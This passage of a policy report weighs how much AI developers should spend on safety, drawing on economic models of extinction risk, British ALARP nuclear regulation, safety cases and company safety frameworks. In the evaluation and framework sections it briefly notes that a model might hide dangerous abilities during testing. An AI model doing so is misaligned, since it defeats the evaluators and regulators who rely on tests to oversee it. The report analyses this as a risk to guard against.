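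To include that question, Jones assumes a single danger that arrives at the end of a decade. If society spends x on safety, the risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. People care only about their own lives. They stop spending when the next dollar would be worth as much to them in ordinary consumption as in safety, which is equal balancing applied to a whole economy.

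The answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or more than a year and a half of output in total. This would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
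| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% |

Spending is lower than in the baseline when it does little to reduce risk, because less is worth spending. Spending is also lower when it is very effective, because a smaller amount achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

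The best amount to spend can also be zero. As an approximation, Jones multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the years available, and the value of the lives that could be saved, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

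Jones also ran the calculation ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given amount of money removes. Jones compares the spending to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts that this was the best amount. The comparison shows that people will accept large economic losses to avoid death. It is little help in estimating α, because governments had good reason to think that keeping people apart would slow a virus, but have much less idea what another billion dollars of AI safety research would achieve.

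Jones's result also conflicts with HSE's three zones. A 1% risk over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year for each person, ten times HSE's upper boundary for the public. Optimal spending would lower it only to about 1 in 1,500. HSE would call this intolerable and ask whether the activity should continue. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

None of this relies on the welfare of future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case to governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. As Jones summarises them, standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against existential risk even if it gives future generations no weight. At Jones's value per life, for example, lowering the risk of death for 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.4 trillion to the United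 States alone.

The same programme would protect people everywhere, but a country of 6 million that counted only its own citizens would value it at $60 billion and might wait for the United States to pay. A company that counts only its own profits has even less reason to pay, so a legal duty would have to make it count harm to everyone.

### The price of removing the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner should pay to eliminate that risk. In their main example, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3%.

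The first answer depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which in these calculations also measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 1, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and with 2 it is about 0.001%. Above 1, the benefit of consumption has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth can't make up for a modest chance of extinction.

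For the second question, Growiec and Prettner report results only for a coefficient of 1, because a more cautious planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly everything to make it safe. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They also try a much smaller danger, a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after fifty years. The planner would still give up 25% of consumption to avoid it in the main example, and between 12% and 98% across the growth and discount rates they try.

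These are the amounts the planner would pay every year, forever, to eliminate the risk completely. Someone might pay £10,000 for a certain cure but not for a treatment that may do nothing. A stopping rule depends on how much risk the next dollar removes, which this calculation leaves out. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but a high willingness to pay for perfect safety doesn't establish that. They would also have to show that more spending reduces the risk, and in Jones's calculations the best amount to spend drops to zero if spending reduces the risk too little.

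### Customers or capability research

Both approaches treat safety spending as money taken from consumption in general. A developer has the narrower choice of how to divide its chips among safety experiments, training more capable models and serving customers. In an unreviewed working paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the chips for safety experiments should come from training or from serving customers.

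The paper models one laboratory through eighteen months of rapid progress, during which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At full speed, the laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The probability of permanently losing human control is then 75%. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe under two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the eighteen months, and no advance in capability may be delayed by more than a year.

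If customers bear the whole cost at a constant rate, safety's share rises to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the probability further, to 51%. The laboratory starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage, and customers lose less at the start, when models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

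In both cases the policy cuts the accumulated danger roughly in half, largely because of how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut that figure to 40%. Gan describes these inputs as judgements about a scenario, not estimates. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends once the eighteen months of progress are complete.

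Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it delays the benefits customers would get from the finished system. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the total computing power customers could use once the research is complete, with the dividing line at about 63.5%. If they could use 95%, finishing is valuable and the computing power for extra safety work should come from customers' current share, but if they could use only 45%, they lose little from delay and capability research should give up some of its share.

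This threshold changes considerably with the assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64% of computing power at the start, the laboratory loses little time by cutting it, so research should contribute any computing power that customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that was for capability research, Anthropic would be above the threshold. A larger allowance for lost services also shifts more of the burden to research, because each further cut hurts customers more.

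Gan's regulator stops when the allowance runs out, and Gan sets the allowance without comparing it to the value of the lives at stake. With the baseline allowance, the best policy still leaves roughly a 50% chance of catastrophe. Tripling the allowance lowers that to between 28% and 34%, depending on how much computing power customers could use afterwards.

### What laboratories spend

The most recent evidence on actual safety spending is limited. Gan cites a figure from Anthropic that safety work took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026. If research used three-quarters of the company's computing power, safety work took 4.5% of the total, close to the 5% in Gan's starting case. The figure covers one company for one week, and another company might define "safety" differently. Growiec and Prettner rely on older figures. About $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic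 AI risks in 2020, and about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022, a number they say has surely grown.

Jones's lowest benchmark, 1% of GDP, is about $290 billion a year for the United States. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 billion a year on research and 6% of that, or $1.2 billion, on safety. It would take about 240 such laboratories to reach the benchmark. No single developer could be expected to close that gap, and Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Researchers also might not be able to use so much money well, in which case the optimal amount of spending under Jones's formula would be lower.

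Several proposals avoid these calculations by fixing a share of resources for safety. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, along with a monthly ceiling on risk.

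These shares are hard to compare because they are measured against different totals. OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it had in 2023, so if its computing power doubled, the pledge would amount to 10% of the new total. In Gan's starting case, research of both kinds uses 55% of computing power. A third of research computing power would be about 18% of the total, more than the 14.8% that customers could fund within the regulator's allowance.

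A fixed share gives a developer a definite stopping point without requiring an estimate of extinction risk. But it stays the same whether the next safety project would be very useful or useless, and it gives developers an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety. Gan notes that inspectors can measure computing power and distinguish training from customer use, but have more trouble distinguishing safety research from capability research, partly because one can advance the other. A constant share also gives up the benefit of acting early, which in Gan's calculation lowers the chance of catastrophe from 58% to 51%.

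### Halting and the cost of waiting

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe and an estimate of how much safety work lowers it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers don't understand their systems well enough to estimate either with confidence. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI. They point out that a bridge collapse can't kill a billion people, and that bridge engineers know roughly how bad a failure could be. Developers of the most advanced AI don't know the limits of what could go wrong.

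Collman and colleagues reviewed safety policies that five AI companies published between 2023 and 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or how it would estimate that risk. The policies mostly listed dangers the companies had already thought of and planned tests for them. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove its absence, especially if the model learns to hide it. Collman and colleagues want companies to also estimate the risk from dangers they haven't foreseen, even if the estimate is a guess. They note that NASA often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

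They accept cost-benefit reasoning and say a developer should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They expect the current approach to fail that test if the estimates are honest, because they think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding. On this view, developers should not build it, even with more safeguards added to the current approach. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion for a fairly cautious planner, who refuses to go ahead if the chance of immediate extinction is above 0.28%.

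One argument against waiting is that people die in the meantime. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) finds that fairly cautious people would accept an extinction risk of no more than about 2% in return for faster growth alone. If AI also halved death rates, even very cautious people would accept about 25%. Extra wealth adds less and less to a good life, but extra years of life can be weighed directly against the years lost to extinction. For example, suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, and AI would raise this to 50 if they survive its arrival. With a 20% chance of immediate death, they would still live another 40 years on average. This reasoning leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would take away their whole lives, while waiting would only delay medical progress for them.

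Few people have to choose between building advanced AI now and never building it, so it is more useful to estimate how many deaths a limited delay would allow. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the population. A year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, counting only people alive today and valuing each life equally.

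Delay lowers the risk only if someone uses the time well. In Gan's calculations, slower progress gives safety research longer to work but also exposes people for longer to models that are already dangerous. If disaster is more likely than not, as MIRI believes, a year of research would need to reduce the risk only slightly to justify waiting. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate by "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, that the chance of AI doom is 0.38%. At that level of risk, a year's delay would have to remove nearly all the risk to save more lives than would be lost by waiting.

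## Judging a claim that enough has been done

A developer that stops adding safeguards may have to justify that decision to someone else, such as a government inspector, an outside auditor or a member of its own board. The assessor is usually given documents written by people who want to release the model and know far more about it than the assessor does. British regulators have long experience of such documents, and ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) sets out how nuclear inspectors review them.

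### The order of the questions

The assessor starts with relevant good practice, which ONR finds in official codes, the work of standards bodies, industry guidance and established practice in the sector. A firm that departs from an official code must show that its alternative is at least as good. Inspectors compare an old plant with the standards for a new one, and the owner must close each gap unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

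For everyday hazards with minor consequences, the assessor may stop there, because the people who wrote the standard have already weighed its costs. If the possible harm is severe or no standard fits, the assessor asks what else the firm could have done. ONR prefers measures that avoid the hazard, followed by designs that tolerate faults, passive protection, automatic protection and, last, measures that only limit the damage. A rough equivalent for AI would start with removing dangerous material from the training data, followed by automatic classifiers, human reviewers and plans for responding to an attack. A developer that considered only classifiers and reviewers would have missed the most effective kind of measure on that ranking.

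The assessor then asks why the firm rejected each option. Each reason has to be specific to that measure and describe a real sacrifice of money, time or trouble. A small reduction in risk now can be safer overall than a larger one several years away, so a firm can't reject a modest filter just because it hopes to have a better one next year.

The cost-benefit analysis comes last because it can compare only the options that someone has listed. ONR sometimes accepts an engineering argument without figures instead. For complex plants with serious hazards, it also wants the firm to analyse how likely different failures are, and to use the results to find weaknesses as well as to check whether it has met a target. A calculation that favours rejecting a measure only supports that decision, and it can't make up for listing too few options.

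Part of this method transfers poorly to AI. ONR doesn't use it for security, because attacks planned by an "intelligent adversary" are hard to estimate numerically. Its security inspectors rely on the government's assessment of threats, the attractiveness and vulnerability of each target, and the harm an attack could do. Much of the danger from AI also comes from deliberate misuse, so an assessor who followed the same reasoning would give little weight to a developer's estimate of how often attacks will happen, and more to how well the safeguards withstood skilled testers.

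ONR also decides whether a firm has met its duty before deciding what to do about any shortfall. In the first decision, it considers only matters within the firm's control. It considers government policy and effects on other firms in the second, and these may persuade it to allow an activity despite a shortfall. An AI developer might argue that if it delays a release, a less careful competitor will take the lead. Under this approach, the developer could not use that argument to show that a safeguard was impracticable. It would have to admit the shortfall and ask the regulator to tolerate it.

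### Who has to prove it

As in *Edwards*, the burden of proof is on the firm, not the inspector, and the firm has to show gross disproportion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that assessors of advanced AI start the same way, by assuming that a system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case that it is safe.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer can decide a case when the evidence is too weak to decide it. Nobody can say whether a £10 million safeguard against biological weapons is worth buying without knowing how likely an attack is. If the regulator had to prove that it was, the developer would win every such case. Under this rule, the developer has to buy the safeguard, even though it might turn out to be useless. The assessor can limit this problem by accepting the developer's refusal if the cost is grossly disproportionate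 even at the highest credible estimate of the harm.

The European Commission challenged the British test in the EU's Court of Justice in March 2005. An EU directive from 1989 requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. Britain's 1974 Act requires this only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The directive doesn't contain this qualification, as the Health and Safety Executive explained. The Commission claimed that the phrase gave employers an escape clause, according to Agence Europe's *Court accepts “reasonably practicable” qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (2007).

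The court dismissed the case, C-127/05, on 14 June 2007. According to the law-report summary of *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2007), the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and the European Commission had not established that the British qualification breached it. In the Health and Safety Executive's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), Bill Callaghan, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, welcomed the result and said Britain had the best workplace safety record in Europe. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, was more cautious, attributing the result to the lack of a sufficiently clear, evidence-based argument from the European Commission. He thought the matter might not be over.

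The Commission therefore lost because it had not proved its case, not because the court gave general approval to cost-benefit reasoning in EU safety law. The case somewhat helps an AI developer who wants cost to count under Article 9 of the AI Act, since it shows that a national rule allowing for cost can survive alongside an EU duty that doesn't mention cost. But the case concerned a directive, which each country implements through its own legislation, whereas the AI Act applies directly. The Act also gives more guidance than the directive did on where risk reduction should end, through the phrase "technically feasible".

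### Signs of a bad demonstration

Many weak arguments are visible in the documents before the assessor checks any of the estimates.

| Sign | How it shows in the documents |
|---|---|
| The firm never listed its options | The file describes existing safeguards and then declares the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Costs and benefits cover different periods | A ten-year cost appears beside a benefit "per year" |
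| The analysis justifies removing a measure | The file cites today's low risk as a reason to switch off a safeguard |
| The firm can't afford the measure | The reason for refusal is a budget, a funding round or a profit margin |
| The firm excuses one gap by its work elsewhere | The file uses phrases such as "global ALARP" or "programme ALARP" |
| The system will soon retire | The file mentions a short remaining life but no binding end date |
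| The baseline is too pessimistic | The worst outcome happens with or without the measure, so its benefit is zero |
| The firm stopped at a target | The estimated risk is below a threshold, and nobody looked for further improvements |

Counting costs and benefits over different periods can reverse a result. The £400,000 filter in the earlier example costs 1.6 times its benefit. If the developer compares ten years of costs with one year of benefits, the ratio becomes 16, and the filter fails even with a disproportion factor of 10. The assessor can catch this by checking that both columns cover the same years.

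British safety engineers call an argument for removing an existing measure "reverse ALARP". Such an argument deserves suspicion because the measure has already proved practicable, and the firm can't recover the money spent building it. The risk may also be low because of the measure the firm wants to remove. Replacing a safeguard is different from removing one. Anthropic, for example, replaced its old classifiers with cheaper ones that did better in testing.

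ONR does not accept affordability alone as a reason for leaving out a safety improvement, but it recognises that a firm making too many improvements at once may make its plant less safe. The firm can spread the work out if it gives a good reason for each delay. An AI developer could use this reasoning to justify introducing customer checks a month after a new classifier, but a shortage of money would not justify releasing a dangerous model without either safeguard.

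ONR accepts an argument based mainly on a plant's short remaining life only if the end date is irrevocably fixed, and even then normally rejects it if the risk is in the intolerable zone. An AI developer may likewise argue that a model will soon be replaced, but companies often keep old models available for customers who depend on them. If the public can download a model, its developer can't withdraw the copies.

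Pessimistic assumptions are harder to notice because they look responsible. In planning for severe nuclear accidents, they can lead a firm to conclude wrongly that nothing more is worth doing. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted every jailbreak as a complete failure and so gave no credit to safeguards that make a jailbroken model's answers less accurate. For severe accidents, ONR recommends realistic estimates. It also wants firms to vary their assumptions to check whether a small change would make the outcome much worse.

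### What a safety case would have to contain

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other hazardous industries later adopted them. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: its scope, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments.

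One example is a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer's case is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, based on capability tests and reports from outside testers. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and software tools, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

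This argument could succeed even if the developer had ignored a cheap filter that would reduce the risk further. To show that further reduction is not reasonably practicable, the safety case needs more. ONR asks the designer of a new reactor to incorporate good practice, to explain how the design evolved from earlier ones and why some features were rejected, and to use risk assessment to look for improvements. The designer must also reach a clear conclusion that no reasonably practicable improvement remains. Adapted to AI, these requirements would call for:

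- a comparison with current good practice that identifies and justifies every departure;
- an account of how the safeguards differ from those of the previous model, including any that the developer dropped;
- a record of every further measure considered, from choosing the training data to monitoring customers, with its cost, the harm it would prevent, the reason for rejecting it and the name of the person who decided;
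- the evidence for each estimate, and how far the estimate could change before the decision did;
- the events that would reopen a rejection, such as a fall in the measure's cost or a new way of attacking the model.

The record has to begin before training. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model behaves badly in tests. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step. Starting early also keeps more options affordable. Removing dangerous material from the training data may be cheap before training, but doing it afterwards means training the model again. If the safety case starts with the finished model, the developer can truthfully say that one of the best measures has become grossly expensive.

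A well-organised safety case can still be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence because they are so hard to write and review well. It is useful to ask the developer which decisions changed because of the safety case. If the developer can't name any, it probably wrote the safety case after making up its mind.

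### What companies have published

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies for SaferAI. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each score could run from 0% (no mention) to 100% (criterion met to the highest standard). One researcher first scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, Cohere had the lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

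Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI scored 13%, and the other nine companies scored between 3% and 9%.

| Criterion | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the maximum acceptable risk, at least in words | 10% | 75% (Meta) |
| Adds a probability to the description | 0% | 10% (Meta, OpenAI and Magic) |
| States the maximum fully in numbers, as probability times severity | 0% | 0% |
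| Consults the public or regulators about the level | 0% | 10% (Google DeepMind) |
| Justifies accepting more risk than other industries do, for example with a cost-benefit analysis | 0% | 0% |

Some companies quantify the harm but not its likelihood. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. An assessor couldn't use that definition to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance was too high.

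For cost-benefit justification, companies were scored on whether, if they accept more risk than the nuclear or aviation industry, they have shown that the benefits make up for it. They were not scored on whether they compared the cost of each safeguard with the harm it would prevent. A company that has set no clear risk tolerance can hardly explain why its tolerance differs from another industry's, so the zeros on this criterion partly repeat the first finding. The criterion also makes up less than 1% of the overall score, so a company could do much better in the rankings without publishing such an analysis.

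Stelling and colleagues assessed only the policies, so a company may do more or less than it promises. They judged whether a commitment existed but didn't test whether it would work. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score covers its policy before the 2026 rewrite. These limitations make the exact ranking doubtful, but they don't affect the main difficulty for an assessor, which is that none of the twelve companies published a complete numerical limit to check a safety case against.

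### How much assessment to buy

Extra testing also takes computing power and staff time, and it may delay a release that would benefit customers. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines how much testing the EU may require from developers of the most capable models. The paper grew out of workshops held by the European AI Office, and several of the Office's staff co-wrote it in a personal capacity.

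EU law requires a regulator's demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues consider a test suitable if it resembles real conditions, detects meaningful changes in ability, measures something relevant to the risk and follows sound scientific practice. It is necessary if every less burdensome test would be less informative, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information. The last condition resembles gross disproportion, but it protects the developer from excessive demands by the regulator. It also takes the company's size into account, which HSE refuses to do when deciding whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable.

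The paper recommends starting with cheap tests, and gives the example of criminals who use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in publicly available software. The simplest of three tests, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. Real attackers get no such help, so a model that clearly fails is unlikely to succeed outside the test. Success is much weaker evidence that the model could help real attackers, so the regulator could then require BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

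Suppose the simple test costs £20,000 and the demanding one £500,000. If four in five models clearly fail the simple test and so skip the demanding one, the average cost per model is £120,000, compared with £500,000 if every model takes the demanding test. The saving disappears if nearly every model passes the simple test, as the strongest ones increasingly do. The method also assumes that models don't hide their abilities during testing, because a model that does can fail the simple test without lacking the abilities it measures.

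Mougan and colleagues say that nobody has a settled method for weighing information against burden. A test's value depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how much harm the change would prevent. For example, if a test has a 5% chance of exposing a flaw that would otherwise cause £20 million of expected harm, and the developer would then fix it for £1 million, the test is worth up to £950,000, so it would be worth buying at £500,000. If the developer would release the model unchanged whatever the result, the test would be worth nothing as a safety measure.

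### Can firms set their own standard?

The main objection to using the British procedure for AI is that its first question depends on good practice, which in AI is young, changes within months, and is largely created by the companies under assessment. Those companies can also weaken it. xAI's draft policy of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version did not. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's policy and found that a promise to update safety cases had become a statement that the company "may" do so. An assessor who treated such policies as the standard would have had to expect less from each company after it rewrote its policy.

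Other industries also help set the standards that apply to them. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts established industry practice, but first checks whether it is still relevant and whether firms adopted it for safety reasons. The regulator expects good practice to change as technology improves and accidents reveal new dangers. Nuclear operators compare their plants with modern standards in periodic reviews, which look at least ten years ahead. An AI assessor would have to make this comparison at every major release.

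The assessor could also use the strongest commitment any company has made on each point as the standard. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted all of these commitments would score 54%, three times the median. The weakest companies could not lower this standard, but it might reward easy promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies with the most advanced models, and a company with a less dangerous model may find strict promises easier to keep.

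Where no established good practice exists, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expects a firm to justify its decision to stop adding safety measures. By the same rule, an AI developer has more to prove when it can't rely on an accepted standard. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on estimates of harm, which are least reliable for the worst dangers.

Independent audits already exist in a limited form. G42 promises annual outside audits of whether it follows its policy. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues examined promised a review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such an audit can reveal a broken promise, but not whether the promise was strict enough. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. In September 2026, six technology companies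 signed a White House accord that covers outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see the options it rejected and talk to the engineers who proposed them. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to such evaluators and OpenAI had pledged to do the same. These commitments are only weeks old, and their value will depend on whether the evaluators can see the company's decisions before a release and publish an unfavourable report without its permission.

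Guidance from a regulator would address the objection most directly, because someone other than the companies would decide what counts as good practice. The EU's Code of Practice already sets out what developers of the most capable models should cover in their risk assessments, but it lets them choose their own acceptance criteria. The draft European standard for high-risk systems also leaves acceptance criteria to developers. The AI Office's workshops found no established method for deciding when a test is proportionate. Nuclear inspectors can compare a reactor with detailed international standards and ask the operator to explain each difference. AI inspectors have no comparable list of safeguards, so they would have to rely much more on the developer's record of which ones it considered and why it rejected any.

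## What fixed legal limits do to the duty to go further

A legal limit and a stopping rule can work together. In HSE's three zones, the upper boundary rules out the worst risks, and the ALARP duty determines how much further a firm must reduce risk. But a numerical limit is easier to check than a judgement about disproportion, so once the law sets such a limit, firms may aim only to meet it and treat the duty to go lower as a paperwork requirement.

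This could happen because the limit is so strict that the stopping rule requires nothing more, because inspectors check only the limit, or because courts treat meeting the limit as enough. The earlier example with five measures shows how much harm is at stake. Misuse of a model causes expected harm of $200 million a year, and the developer can add refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and human review, in that order, and finally withdraw a feature. With a disproportion factor of 3, the stopping rule requires the first three measures, which leaves $30 million of expected harm a year.

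| Legal limit on yearly harm | Measures needed to meet it | Harm left if nobody looks further | Harm left if the stopping rule also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | The first four | $21 million | $21 million |
| $50 million | The first two | $40 million | $30 million |
| $150 million | Refusal training | $100 million | $30 million |

### Limits stricter than the stopping point

A limit of $25 million forces the developer to add human review, which costs $45 million a year and prevents $9 million of harm. A stopping rule with a factor of 3 would not require the review, because it costs five times the harm it prevents, so the limit alone determines what the developer must do. Lawmakers might still want the limit, for example because the victims gain nothing from the model. They would then be making the developer spend $36 million a year more than the review is worth at standard prices.

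The duty to go further could matter again later. Suppose someone invents a safeguard that costs $1 million a year and would prevent $5 million of the remaining harm. The stopping rule would require it, but a developer that only had to meet the limit could ignore it.

Regulators have set limits at very different levels. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of how often regulators would tolerate an accident that kills 1,000 people. The chance treated as unacceptable is 1 in 10,000 a year under British criteria for transporting dangerous substances, and 1 in a billion a year under Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but probably not enough to explain a 100,000-fold gap. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few worked them out by weighing costs and benefits.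 A limit that lawmakers borrowed for AI could therefore happen to fall on either side of the stopping point.

### Inspectors who check only the limit

Refusal training alone meets a limit of $150 million, leaving $100 million of harm. If inspectors end the inspection there, the developer never adds classifiers or identity checks, which together would prevent another $70 million of harm for $35 million. An inspector with many firms to visit has a reason to end it there, because finding those two measures means asking what else the developer could have done and checking its answers.

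Dutch environmental policy aimed to protect health by keeping the probability of death below defined limits, according to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiation protection* (1994). Dutch licensing policy also referred to ALARA, as Van Heuverswyn notes in *Legal uncertainty of safety principles such as ALARA*. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005), Ale's study of major industrial hazards in Britain and the Netherlands, warns that the same number may not mean the same thing in both countries. For instance, a risk of 1 in a million a year could be the most that one country allows, while in the scheme used by Britain's HSE it is the level below which inspectors usually stop pressing for further measures.

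Ale was nevertheless surprised that the two countries had such similar levels of risk and land use. This similarity counts against the idea that a system built around limits must leave people in more danger, but it doesn't show that the Dutch duty to go further reduced risk. The strict Dutch limit could have achieved by itself what the British achieved with a looser limit and ALARP.

American nuclear plants provide stronger evidence that a duty to go further can survive alongside a fixed limit. Workers there may receive up to 5,000 millirem of radiation a year, and until now their employers have also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In 2022, 58% of the people monitored at commercial light-water reactors had no measurable dose. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International takes this figure from a 2025 paper by Idaho National Laboratory researchers, who want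 to abolish ALARA and call it "overly effective". Some of those monitored probably had jobs with little exposure anyway, so the whole 58% can't be attributed to ALARA. But critics' complaint that ALARA makes firms do too much suggests that it still affects what firms do and hasn't become mere paperwork.

#### A number beside a cost test

One reason may be that some American rules specify exactly what inspectors should check after a plant has met its numerical targets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix I to Part 50* (2014) covers the radioactive material that reactors release in normal operation. It sets design objectives, which are targets rather than legal limits. For example, liquid releases from one reactor should give nobody outside the plant a whole-body dose of more than 3 millirem a year, about 3% of the ICRP's limit for the public.

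A designer who meets the objectives still has to apply a cost-benefit test. The plant must include every item of "reasonably demonstrated technology" that reduces the total dose to people within 50 miles at a favourable cost-benefit ratio. The designer adds these items one at a time, starting with the best value, as in the procedure for the five measures. The rule values each man-rem avoided at $1,000. A man-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people.

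The designer would therefore have to install equipment that costs $50,000 a year and spares the population 80 man-rem, because its benefit is $80,000. If it spared them only 30 man-rem, the designer could leave it out. The test gives cost and benefit equal weight, so it is weaker than the gross disproportion test. But everyone uses the same price per man-rem, and an inspector can repeat the calculation.

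Meeting fixed numbers can still replace the duty to go further. The rules allowed firms that had applied for construction permits between January 1971 and June 1976 to skip the cost-benefit test if their designs met an older set of numbers that the commission's staff had proposed.

The other detail is the price, which the commission adopted in the 1970s as an "interim measure" and set at $1,000. That figure was still in the text when CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, checked it on 26 August 2026. Equipment now costs several times as much, so the same price justifies fewer measures. Lawmakers who put a number in a stopping rule have to update it, just as they would a limit.

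### Courts that treat compliance as enough

Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire from 1971 to 1989, in noise of 85 to 90 decibels, and lost some of her hearing. A government code of practice from 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels. The Factories Act 1961 set no decibel limit but required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an employer who followed the code had also met the Act's wider duty.

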